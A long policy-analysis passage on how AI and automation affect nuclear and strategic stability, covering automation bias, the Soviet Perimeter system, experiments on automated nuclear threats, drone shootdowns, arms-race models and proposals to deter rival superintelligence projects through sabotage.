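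Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, since Petrov controlled no weapons and his superiors could have waited for radar to confirm the alarm. But they were unusually afraid of an American attack that year, partly because of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that officials fed it mainly information that confirmed their suspicions. Its biased results contributed to a scare in which the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

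A human check is useful only if the person is more likely to pass on a real alarm than a false one. Suppose a watch officer passes on 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. Passing this check multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by nine (0.9/0.1). If the officer has learned that the machine is usually right and passes on 99% of real alarms and 80% of false ones, the odds rise by only about a quarter.

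Human control of a weapon can add little protection against error. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, even though people were at the controls. Horowitz attributes the deaths to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe, and treats them as a case of automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output over better evidence.

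He also cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who asked people to do a monitoring task with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse. They missed events it didn't flag and followed its bad advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct.

Petrov and the Patriot crews were all "in the loop", but Petrov had his own idea of what an attack should look like, while the Patriot crews were mostly looking at tracks the machine had already labelled. Removing the crews would not have saved the aircraft, because the label would still have been wrong.

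Removing people might prevent some accidents because, as Horowitz points out, tired, angry or poorly trained people make fatal mistakes too. He also doubts that armed forces would fully automate missile warning, because they test their systems strictly and want to keep control of their most destructive weapons. But a government could lose the human check that Petrov provided without deciding to automate. It might cut the number of watch officers because the software seems good, or the officers might stop questioning the software.

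### Perimeter and the certainty of retaliation

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an officer doubted a real alarm or a leader died before giving an order. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Most accounts add that it would fire rockets that broadcast the launch order to the forces.

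Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If the usual description is right, the machine determined whether the leaders were gone, and that judgement gave an officer the authority to make the final decision to retaliate.

Such a system could make a government less hasty. Suppose an attack would kill the leaders before they could respond 60% of the time, so retaliation would follow only 40% of the time. A Perimeter that worked 90% of the time would raise the chance of retaliation to 94% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9). An enemy would then have little hope of escaping retaliation by killing the leaders. Leaders who received an uncertain warning could turn the system on and wait, because their deaths would be unlikely to prevent a response.

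The same machine could also retaliate by mistake, but only if its sensors registered an explosion that was not an attack and its link to the leaders failed. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening on a given day, independently of the other, the chance of both happening that day would be one in a million. But one event could cause both, such as an accident with a Soviet warhead near a communications centre. If the link failed in one out of ten false detections, the risk would be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

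Leaders would also be most likely to turn the system on during a crisis or a conventional war, when enemy bombs or cyberattacks might already have cut their communications. The officer in the bunker could still refuse to fire, but without communications he would have little evidence to contradict the machine's conclusion.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it can't have done much to deter the United States, but it could still have reassured Soviet leaders that they had time to wait. The United States sought some of the same assurance without a machine. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave officers authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances, which kept a person's judgement in the process but added the risk that an officer would act on his own. In 2019 the defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster weapons might oblige the United States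 to build an automated response system of its own.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automated launch can serve aggression as well as deterrence. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car will probably win, because only the other driver can still prevent the crash. Similarly, a leader who hands a nuclear decision to a machine makes the threat easier to believe, because the leader can no longer change their mind. If both sides do this, neither can back down to avoid a nuclear war.

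Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. The scenario was set in 2030, after Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Participants first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, and then a threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries. In some versions Putin kept the decision for himself, while in others AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

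The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public as participants. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56% thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Automation strengthened the threat. When a computer controlled the launch, participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than when Putin kept control, and 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11%. They also put the chance of a mistaken launch 13 points higher.

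Some of that effect may have come from a sentence telling participants explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second experiment with about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to cross the line.

In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read all three versions, again without the stronger wording.

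| Average answer from MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, AI launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of a mistaken launch | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs found the automated threat no more credible than the other nuclear threat, and the small difference in their estimates of accident risk could be due to chance. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a machine would respond. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters because such a machine was unprecedented.

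These results are decent evidence that an automated threat could tempt an aggressor, but the temptation looks modest. The scenario told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, but a real government would have trouble proving that it had no hidden off switch. The experiments also measured only how the target might react. Horowitz points out elsewhere that leaders usually want to control escalation themselves and so avoid tying their hands.

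### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, used wargames to test whether the absence of a crew could explain such a difference. The drones in his games were remotely piloted, so people still made the decisions. The results apply to autonomous aircraft only because those also have no crew.

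He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis. Katunia, a fictional country in a border dispute with an American ally, had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard were dead.

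The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and none recommended military strikes. "We are not going to war over a Predator," said an officer on one of these teams. An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also decided to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

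The split is unlikely to be an accident, even with only seven games. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would be a one in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. The games could not separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of the crew's deaths, but a survey of 158 US military officers helped to do so. The officers chose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. They preferred milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

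In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump approved airstrikes, then called them off, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. Still, the loss of an uncrewed aircraft had nearly led to airstrikes. Deaths do not always lead to retaliation. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people, and President Nixon sent a large force to the region but ordered no strikes.

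Governments may also take more risks when losing an aircraft doesn't mean losing a crew. MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg saying that states are more willing to use drones in disputes because nobody is on board. In another of his wargames, players were also more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. He concludes in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent but escalation less likely.

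Replacing crewed aircraft with drones makes serious fighting less likely only if the lower risk from each shootdown outweighs any increase in shootdowns. Suppose two rivals shoot down two crewed aircraft a year between them, and each shootdown has a 20% chance of leading to serious fighting. That would mean serious fighting about once every two and a half years. If the chance is only 4% for a drone, switching to drones makes the rivals safer as long as they shoot down fewer than ten a year. Nobody knows the real figures, and the chance may not stay constant. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from a state with few drones.

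The restraint he found applies when a machine is attacked. If an autonomous aircraft kills people by mistake, its owner will have to persuade the other side that nobody ordered the attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a similar worry that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to show that an incident involving software was an accident. He suggests an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which governments would share information about the systems they deploy. He expects it to work best in peacetime.

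The loss of an uncrewed aircraft or submarine carrying nuclear weapons could hardly be a minor incident. Such a craft might still help a state with few weapons, because it could stay on patrol for months and be harder to destroy than a bomber on the ground. But nobody would be aboard to make a judgement in an emergency. The United States chose not to pursue an uncrewed nuclear bomber when it developed the B-21. Russia has been more willing to consider such weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo.

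### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz has good reason to expect more risky automation from states that doubt their second-strike capability, because a secure state has little to gain from it. In the Perimeter example, automation raised the chance of retaliation from 40% to 94%. A state that already had a 95% chance would reach only 99.5% but would run the same risk of a mistaken launch.

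Some evidence fits the hypothesis. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the most sensitive nuclear tasks. Horowitz links Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its sense of conventional inferiority, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Perimeter is harder to explain, because the Soviet Union built it despite having thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines and mobile missiles. The hypothesis can account for this only if second-strike capability includes having someone survive to give the order, which was the third of Wohlstetter's hurdles.

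The type of government may matter too. Autocrats often distrust their soldiers, and some promote officers for loyalty over competence to guard against coups. A pilot can turn an aircraft against the regime, whereas a few loyalists could control many robotic aircraft from a central post. In nuclear command, automation would reduce the number of people who could refuse an order. Horowitz therefore expects autocracies to accept more risk, although he acknowledges that a ruler who wants to control everything may also dislike handing power to a machine. Perimeter, on the usual account, is hard to explain by distrust of soldiers, because it gave a junior officer authority at an extremely dangerous moment.

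None of this amounts to a test. Horowitz says the evidence does not yet support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and they keep their command systems secret. Some of them are both autocratic and vulnerable, which makes it hard to tell which trait matters. In a survey of 85 experts that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, a large majority thought emerging technologies such as AI raised the risk of unintended nuclear escalation, but they were giving informed opinions about systems that mostly do not exist yet.

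If Horowitz is right, automated launch could be dangerous in most states that adopted it, even if a secure state could use it with less harm. The governments most eager to adopt it would be those with the most reason to fear an attack, and so the most likely to turn it on in a crisis. This would support the tendency claim about automated launch, though part of the danger would come from which states adopted it.

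### Promises of human control

Governments have mostly responded by promising that people will stay in charge. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than the American policy because it left out the warning and analysis that inform the decision.

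In late 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to extend the principle. In resolution 80/23, it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons, and three of those six had already promised human control. Their opposition is poor evidence that they intend to hand launch decisions to machines, because a government may accept the principle and still object to the Assembly setting rules for its nuclear command.

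The resolution's supporters have little influence over the forces it concerns. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early warning. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*).

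A summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 had seemed more promising because it brought together Trump, Xi and Putin. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reported that limits on AI in nuclear command were on the draft agenda, although Moscow was wary of formal restrictions. The summit's declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported.

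Trump and Xi may have gone further in private. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. The Straits Times reported this American account in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement Bessent described covers more than nuclear weapons but requires very little. The air campaign against Iran would have complied because the president ordered it, however briefly anyone looked at each target.

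### What a person in the loop can do

A person meant to stop a machine's mistake needs time to think, evidence from outside the machine and the authority to refuse. Petrov had a little of each. A president under a launch-on-warning policy might have four minutes, a screen showing one software-generated assessment and officers waiting for an order. Both the Biden–Xi statement and Bessent's version of the Trump–Xi agreement would allow this.

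A person can distrust a machine and still fail to stop it. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a faulty sensor. The pilots tried to counteract it, but Boeing had not told the first crew that the software existed. Operators can also have less authority in practice than the rules give them. The Soviet military reprimanded Petrov for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm, which is unlikely to have encouraged other officers to report their doubts.

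Even a badly informed person provides some protection. If only a person can fire, a software fault can't start a nuclear war by itself, and the person may hesitate for reasons that nobody wrote into the procedure. A rival can also telephone a person and offer a bargain. Keeping the promises would rule out the automated threat in the British experiments, so they have some value.

Checking that a government has kept such a promise is much harder than counting its missiles, because outsiders cannot directly see how autonomous a system is. The government itself may not know how much control its officers have kept. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told reporters that AI is spreading through early warning, intelligence and reconnaissance, and that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will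 Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026)).

Governments could give the person on watch better evidence. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes that the United States, China and Russia notify each other before they launch certain missiles and space rockets. An officer who knew that a test was due would have something besides the machine's output to go on. Russia already has such agreements with both the others, but the United States and China have none with each other. China could also set up a risk reduction centre, staffed around the clock, like those in the United States and Russia. The United States used its centre on 11 September 2001 to assure Russia that American defensive measures were not aimed at it. China has rebuffed calls for new notification agreements, but it voluntarily gave notice of two missile tests in the Pacific, in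 2024 and 2026.

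## Deployment tempo: how fast new capabilities enter a force

People on watch learn from experience which alarms to doubt, and they need time with the same equipment to do it. When new equipment arrives quickly, they may not get that time. A rival government that sees new capabilities arriving quickly, or fears that they soon will, may build more weapons or attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

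### Richardson's equations

The idea that arms breed more arms is older than nuclear weapons. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, later wrote that the growth of European armaments, and the fear it caused, "made war inevitable". Between the world wars the Quaker physicist Lewis Fry Richardson turned this idea into a pair of equations. If x and y are the amounts two states spend on arms, then

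dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b measure how strongly each state's own spending restrains it from arming further, for instance because taxpayers object. The terms g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

Spending settles at a steady level if ab is greater than kl. If kl is greater, and both states have some grievance, spending grows without limit. The next table uses invented figures, with a = b = 0.4 and g = h = 10, and measures time in years.

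| k | l | kl, compared with ab = 0.16 | Where spending settles | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 100 and 100 | Half the remaining gap closes every 7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 900 and 700 | Half the remaining gap closes every 55 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Nowhere | Spending eventually doubles every 7 years |

The competition never settles if both states become more reactive. If only one does, it settles at seven to nine times its original level, but so slowly that anyone living through it would call it an arms race.

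A faster tempo does not by itself make a stable competition unstable. Suppose both governments do everything twice as fast, which doubles all six coefficients. Then ab and kl both quadruple, and spending reaches the same level in half the time. In this model, a faster tempo can destabilise the competition if it speeds up the reactions more than the restraint. For example, a defence ministry that can buy commercial software within a month might respond to a rival's purchase almost at once, while its legislature still reviews the cost once a year. That would raise k and leave a unchanged.

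The equations also model governments as acting by reflex. Wohlstetter complained that arms-race theory assumed "totally mechanical or instinctual behavior", in which governments respond only to the last move and never look ahead.

### Wohlstetter, Nacht and the missing race

In the 1970s many American scientists and officials believed that the United States was driving an arms race with the Soviet Union. They thought American planners exaggerated future Soviet forces, prepared for even worse, and so bought weapons that the Soviet Union had to answer. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, put more of the blame on technology, which he said had developed a momentum of its own. Wohlstetter attacked these beliefs in "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (1974) and "Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?" (1976), which Zarate and Sokolski reprint.

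He compared the 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that American defence secretaries gave Congress from 1962 to 1972 with what the Soviet Union deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and even the top of the range reached the true figure only nine times. The "missile gap" had been a real overestimate, but only of intercontinental missiles. In the same years, American intelligence had greatly underestimated the shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe.

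American spending on strategic forces also fell, whereas an arms race would be expected to raise it. In 1976 dollars, the budget went from $32.6 billion in fiscal year 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976. By 1972, the total explosive power of the stockpile had fallen to about 40 percent of its peak.

Michael Nacht, a specialist in arms control, replied in "The Delicate Balance of Error" (1975). He objected to Wohlstetter's depiction of people who wanted to slow military innovation as modern Luddites, and he compared the forecasts with the true totals in a way that made the forecasts seem to improve over time. Wohlstetter answered that the Soviet Union had already built most of the missiles in each total by the time of the forecast. He imagined a forecaster who predicts ten new launchers every year while the adversary builds 100. In the first year the forecast is 10 against a true total of 100. By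 the tenth it is 910 against 1,000, which looks much more accurate but is still 90 too low. When Wohlstetter counted only the silos that the Soviet Union had yet to start, the typical forecast predicted about a third of them, and the forecasts got worse over the years.

Wohlstetter had the stronger argument. His figures are strong evidence that American officials did not habitually exaggerate the number of Soviet launchers in the 1960s, and that American strategic spending was not spiralling upwards. They are weaker evidence that the two sides were not reacting to each other. In the first row of the table, a state that starts at 200 against a rival at 20 at first cuts its spending by 64 a year while its rival adds 62. One side's spending can therefore fall while the other's grows, even though each is reacting to the other and the reaction settles. With the coefficients in the last row, the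 richer state would also cut its spending at first, but would start raising it again in less than a year and a half. American budgets fell for fifteen years after 1961, which is hard to reconcile with those coefficients.

Spending can also fall while a force changes in ways that matter for first-strike stability. By Wohlstetter's own count, American offensive warheads increased by about half between the late 1950s and 1972, though their average yield fell even faster. He thought it absurd to count a small warhead as equal to one a thousand times as powerful. But a missile with several small, accurate warheads can threaten several silos, and a country can add such missiles without spending more overall.

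Wohlstetter argued more broadly that new technology had often made the balance safer. He drew on the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1958 that innovation lets governments redirect military budgets instead of enlarging them, and that a ban on better weapons may encourage them to build more of the old ones. Wohlstetter's main examples were hydrogen bombs and long-range rockets, which people had expected to make war more destructive and more likely. But fusion technology also made medium-sized warheads lighter and cheaper, so engineers could fit them to missiles in submarines and underground silos, where they were much harder to destroy than bombers on a runway. A general slowdown in the 1950s would have left the bombers exposed for longer. Governments also did not deploy everything they could invent. The United States spent ten years on a nuclear-powered aircraft and nine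 on the XB-70 bomber before cancelling both.

These examples refute the claim that innovation is destabilising in itself, but they are not a fair sample of innovations. The same decades produced accurate multiple-warhead missiles, which gave each side a better reason to strike first. The examples also depended on having time to adapt. Wohlstetter described American planners adjusting to the new rockets step by step, as the dangers and opportunities became clearer.

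### Lead times

The forecasts mattered because weapons took so long to build. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Congress in 1963 that planners had to estimate the enemy's forces at least five years ahead, which meant guessing at decisions the enemy had not yet made. They did get some notice. The Soviet Union needed about a year and a half to complete a missile silo after starting it, and about two and a half years for a submarine's missile launchers. If American intelligence saw the work begin, planners knew roughly what would be ready and when. Only the rest was guesswork:

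years of guesswork = own lead time − notice of the rival's deployment

Planners needed 5 years to field a response but had only 1.5 years' notice of what a rival would deploy, so they had to guess 3.5 years ahead. If both sides worked twice as fast, that would fall to 1.75 years. If only the rival sped up, it would rise to 4.25 years, and if only the planners' own side did, it would fall to 1 year. A faster tempo can therefore calm an arms race, because a government that can respond quickly has less reason to arm against threats that may never appear.

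The benefit of being able to respond quickly depends on noticing what the rival has done. A government can photograph a rival's missile silo during construction, but new target-recognition software makes no visible change to an old drone. The government might not learn of the software until the drone was in combat, so its planners would have to guess at the rival's present strength as well as its future strength. Cautious planners might then assume the worst even if they could respond within a month.

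Wohlstetter's practice of looking ten or fifteen years ahead also relied on long lead times. It still works for submarines and missile silos, which take years to build, but less well for software that might help find submarines, because a navy could install several generations of it during the life of a single submarine.

### When a declining state attacks

A state that is falling behind may fight because it expects to do worse later. This is preventive war, as distinct from pre-emption, in which a state attacks because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent. Both sides could do better with a bargain, since war destroys things they both want. In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argued that they fail to reach one because of large, rapid shifts in power. The rising state would like to promise its rival generous treatment later, but both sides know it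 will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger.

A model with two periods shows where tempo comes in. Something worth 1 is at stake in each period. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, and the winner would keep the stakes in both periods, but fighting destroys a share d of them. War now is therefore worth 2p(1 − d). If the declining state waits, the most its rival can concede is everything at stake in the present period, which is worth 1. In the next period the declining state's chance of winning drops by D. Its rival then has to offer it only as much as it could expect from fighting, which is (p − D)(1 − d). So the declining state fights now if

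2p(1 − d) > 1 + (p − D)(1 − d), or p + D > 1/(1 − d)

Suppose p is 0.7 and war destroys a tenth of the stakes. The right-hand side is then 1.11, so the state fights if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than 0.41. If war destroys three-tenths, the drop would have to exceed 0.73, which is impossible because the chance is only 0.7 to begin with.

A sudden decline is more dangerous here than a slow one. A fall from 0.7 to 0.2 in a single period leads to war when d is 0.1. If the same fall came in steps of 0.1, no single step would reach the threshold, and the rival could make a new concession after each one.

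This reassuring result depends on the two periods being equally important. If the later stakes are V times as large as the present ones, the condition becomes

p + V × D > 1/(1 − d)

With V = 10, a drop of just over 0.04 is enough for war when war destroys a tenth of the stakes, and about 0.07 is enough when it destroys three-tenths. A gradual decline can therefore cause a war if leaders think that whoever is ahead at the end will stay ahead for generations. Even then, no drop would justify a war that destroyed nine-tenths of the stakes, because the right-hand side would be 10 and the left could not exceed 7.7. A rival with a secure second-strike capability can make war that destructive. The same rapid shift in power may therefore lead to an attack on a state without nuclear weapons but only to anxiety about a state that has them.

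Real governments would also have to estimate these quantities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. Two governments that disagree about who is ahead might both go to war expecting to win. A government might also attack to prevent a decline that would never have happened.

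### Sabotaging a rival's superintelligence project

The most developed proposal for managing such a shift concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicted that no great power would accept a rival building it alone. They described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance expects others to sabotage the project. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate through cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres.

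In the model, a state that expects a rival to gain superintelligence faces a very large D and a very large V, because it may lose nearly all its power for good. Sabotage also looks much less destructive than war, so d seems small. A preventive attack is most attractive under these conditions, and MAIM is an attempt to make the threat of one a warning that both sides understand.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy divides the prediction into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China feeling threatened. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would do enough sabotage to delay the American effort by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back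 down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give the whole prediction about a 25% chance. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, but they are an example of how someone can find each step fairly likely and still doubt the whole.

Delaney also points out that MAIM only works if AI improves at a moderate speed. If AI improves too quickly, China may not notice in time. If it improves too slowly, the United States may never get far enough ahead to threaten China's survival. He thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond.

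#### Seeing what the rival is doing

Many critics doubt that states could observe rivals' AI development well enough for deterrence to work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) uses DeepSeek as its main example. In January 2025 the Chinese company surprised senior American policymakers with a strong model built at unusually low cost. Intelligence agencies that concentrate on chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough that comes from a better algorithm. They could also mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and recommend an attack on it. If each side fears that the other is about to attack its data centres, both have a reason to strike first, as in Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack on bomber bases.

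Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, criticises MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He repeats an objection he had made earlier with two colleagues, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would offer one country complete dominance.

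If Mazarr is right, the drop D is small in each period, but in the model even small drops are enough to prompt an attack when the later stakes are large. His argument is therefore most convincing if progress is gradual and the lead is temporary, because a rival that expects to catch up has much less reason to attack. He acknowledges that leaders who believed in a sudden and decisive advantage might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

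In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), both of the Center for AI Safety, reply to the critics that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous and tempt states to attack, with or without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would at least give states agreed steps of escalation, continuing talks and eventually ways to verify what the other side was doing. They add that warnings can deter without being exact. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

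Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the critics often compare MAIM with a calm world that may not be available. Their answer about the threshold is less convincing. They would treat "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems, as the danger sign. But Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building AI, and a company could hand over the remaining tasks one at a time. A rival would see human involvement shrinking but no clear point at which it ended. Hendrycks and Khoja also rely on projections that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If it took weeks, an intelligence agency might not confirm what was happening until it was too late to interfere.

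#### Whether to protect the data centres

Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI systems so that nobody could expect to gain by attacking them. He compares this with the protected nuclear forces of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to keep AI projects visible and vulnerable, because a rival might see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 study of possible AI regimes, likewise concludes that deterrence by sabotage can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and disrupt it.

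Wohlstetter's argument for protecting weapons doesn't settle this, because a superintelligence project, unlike a retaliatory force, can threaten a rival that doesn't attack. Sheltering the project protects what the rival fears, and building the shelter can itself provoke an attack. Suppose sabotage would succeed 70% of the time today but only 20% once a new underground data centre is finished. The drop of 0.5 exceeds the threshold of 0.41 in the first version of the model, so the rival has a reason to act before construction ends. Protecting the project only against hackers could also push a rival towards more violent methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

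A state can also try to reduce the damage it would suffer if it fell behind. Better protection for power grids, hospitals and military communications would make a rival's lead less frightening without shielding a bid for dominance, and Mazarr also wants this resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar approach that combines a more resilient AI industry with the means to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. In the model, success would reduce both V and D.

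#### Whether anyone would attack

Precedents for sabotage include the Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, but neither target had a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it has nearly arrived. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was plainly improving itself very quickly.

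The threat would be smaller if nuclear deterrence survived superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that it probably would, because countermeasures could protect nuclear forces from even a very capable AI. In the same collection, RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could improve strategic stability. Faster progress would shorten the period in which governments have to guess who is ahead, but it would also make each shift in power more abrupt. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if Fearon is right and the weaker side can still retaliate.

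### Fielding systems before people understand them

A fast tempo can cause accidents even if no rival reacts to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes three stages that people often go through with a new technology. At first they think it works better than it does, and they stop looking for its errors. Disappointments and accidents then make them distrust it, often even after it has improved. With enough experience, their expectations come to match its performance, which he calls calibration. Some inventions, such as DVD players, skip the first two stages because they improve steadily and people's expectations rise with them.

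Horowitz considers the overconfident stage the most dangerous for strategic stability. An armed force might rely too heavily on warning software, or take risks in a crisis because it overestimates what its surveillance can detect. His research with Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it, so a force that gives new tools to many beginners at once should expect overconfidence.

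Rapid research progress may fix a system's flaws before they do much harm, while slow progress may lead an armed force not to deploy the system at all. The danger is greatest at intermediate speeds, when a system is impressive enough to deploy but still has serious faults. A government can therefore increase the danger by lowering the standard a system must meet before deployment.

The Pentagon's "AI-first" memorandum of January 2026, with its 30-day deadline for new commercial models, moved in that direction for office and planning software. GenAI.mil then gained users far faster than an organisation that large can train people to spot a chatbot's mistakes. The analyst who trusted a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship behaved much as Horowitz's first stage predicts, although one incident can't show how common such mistakes are.

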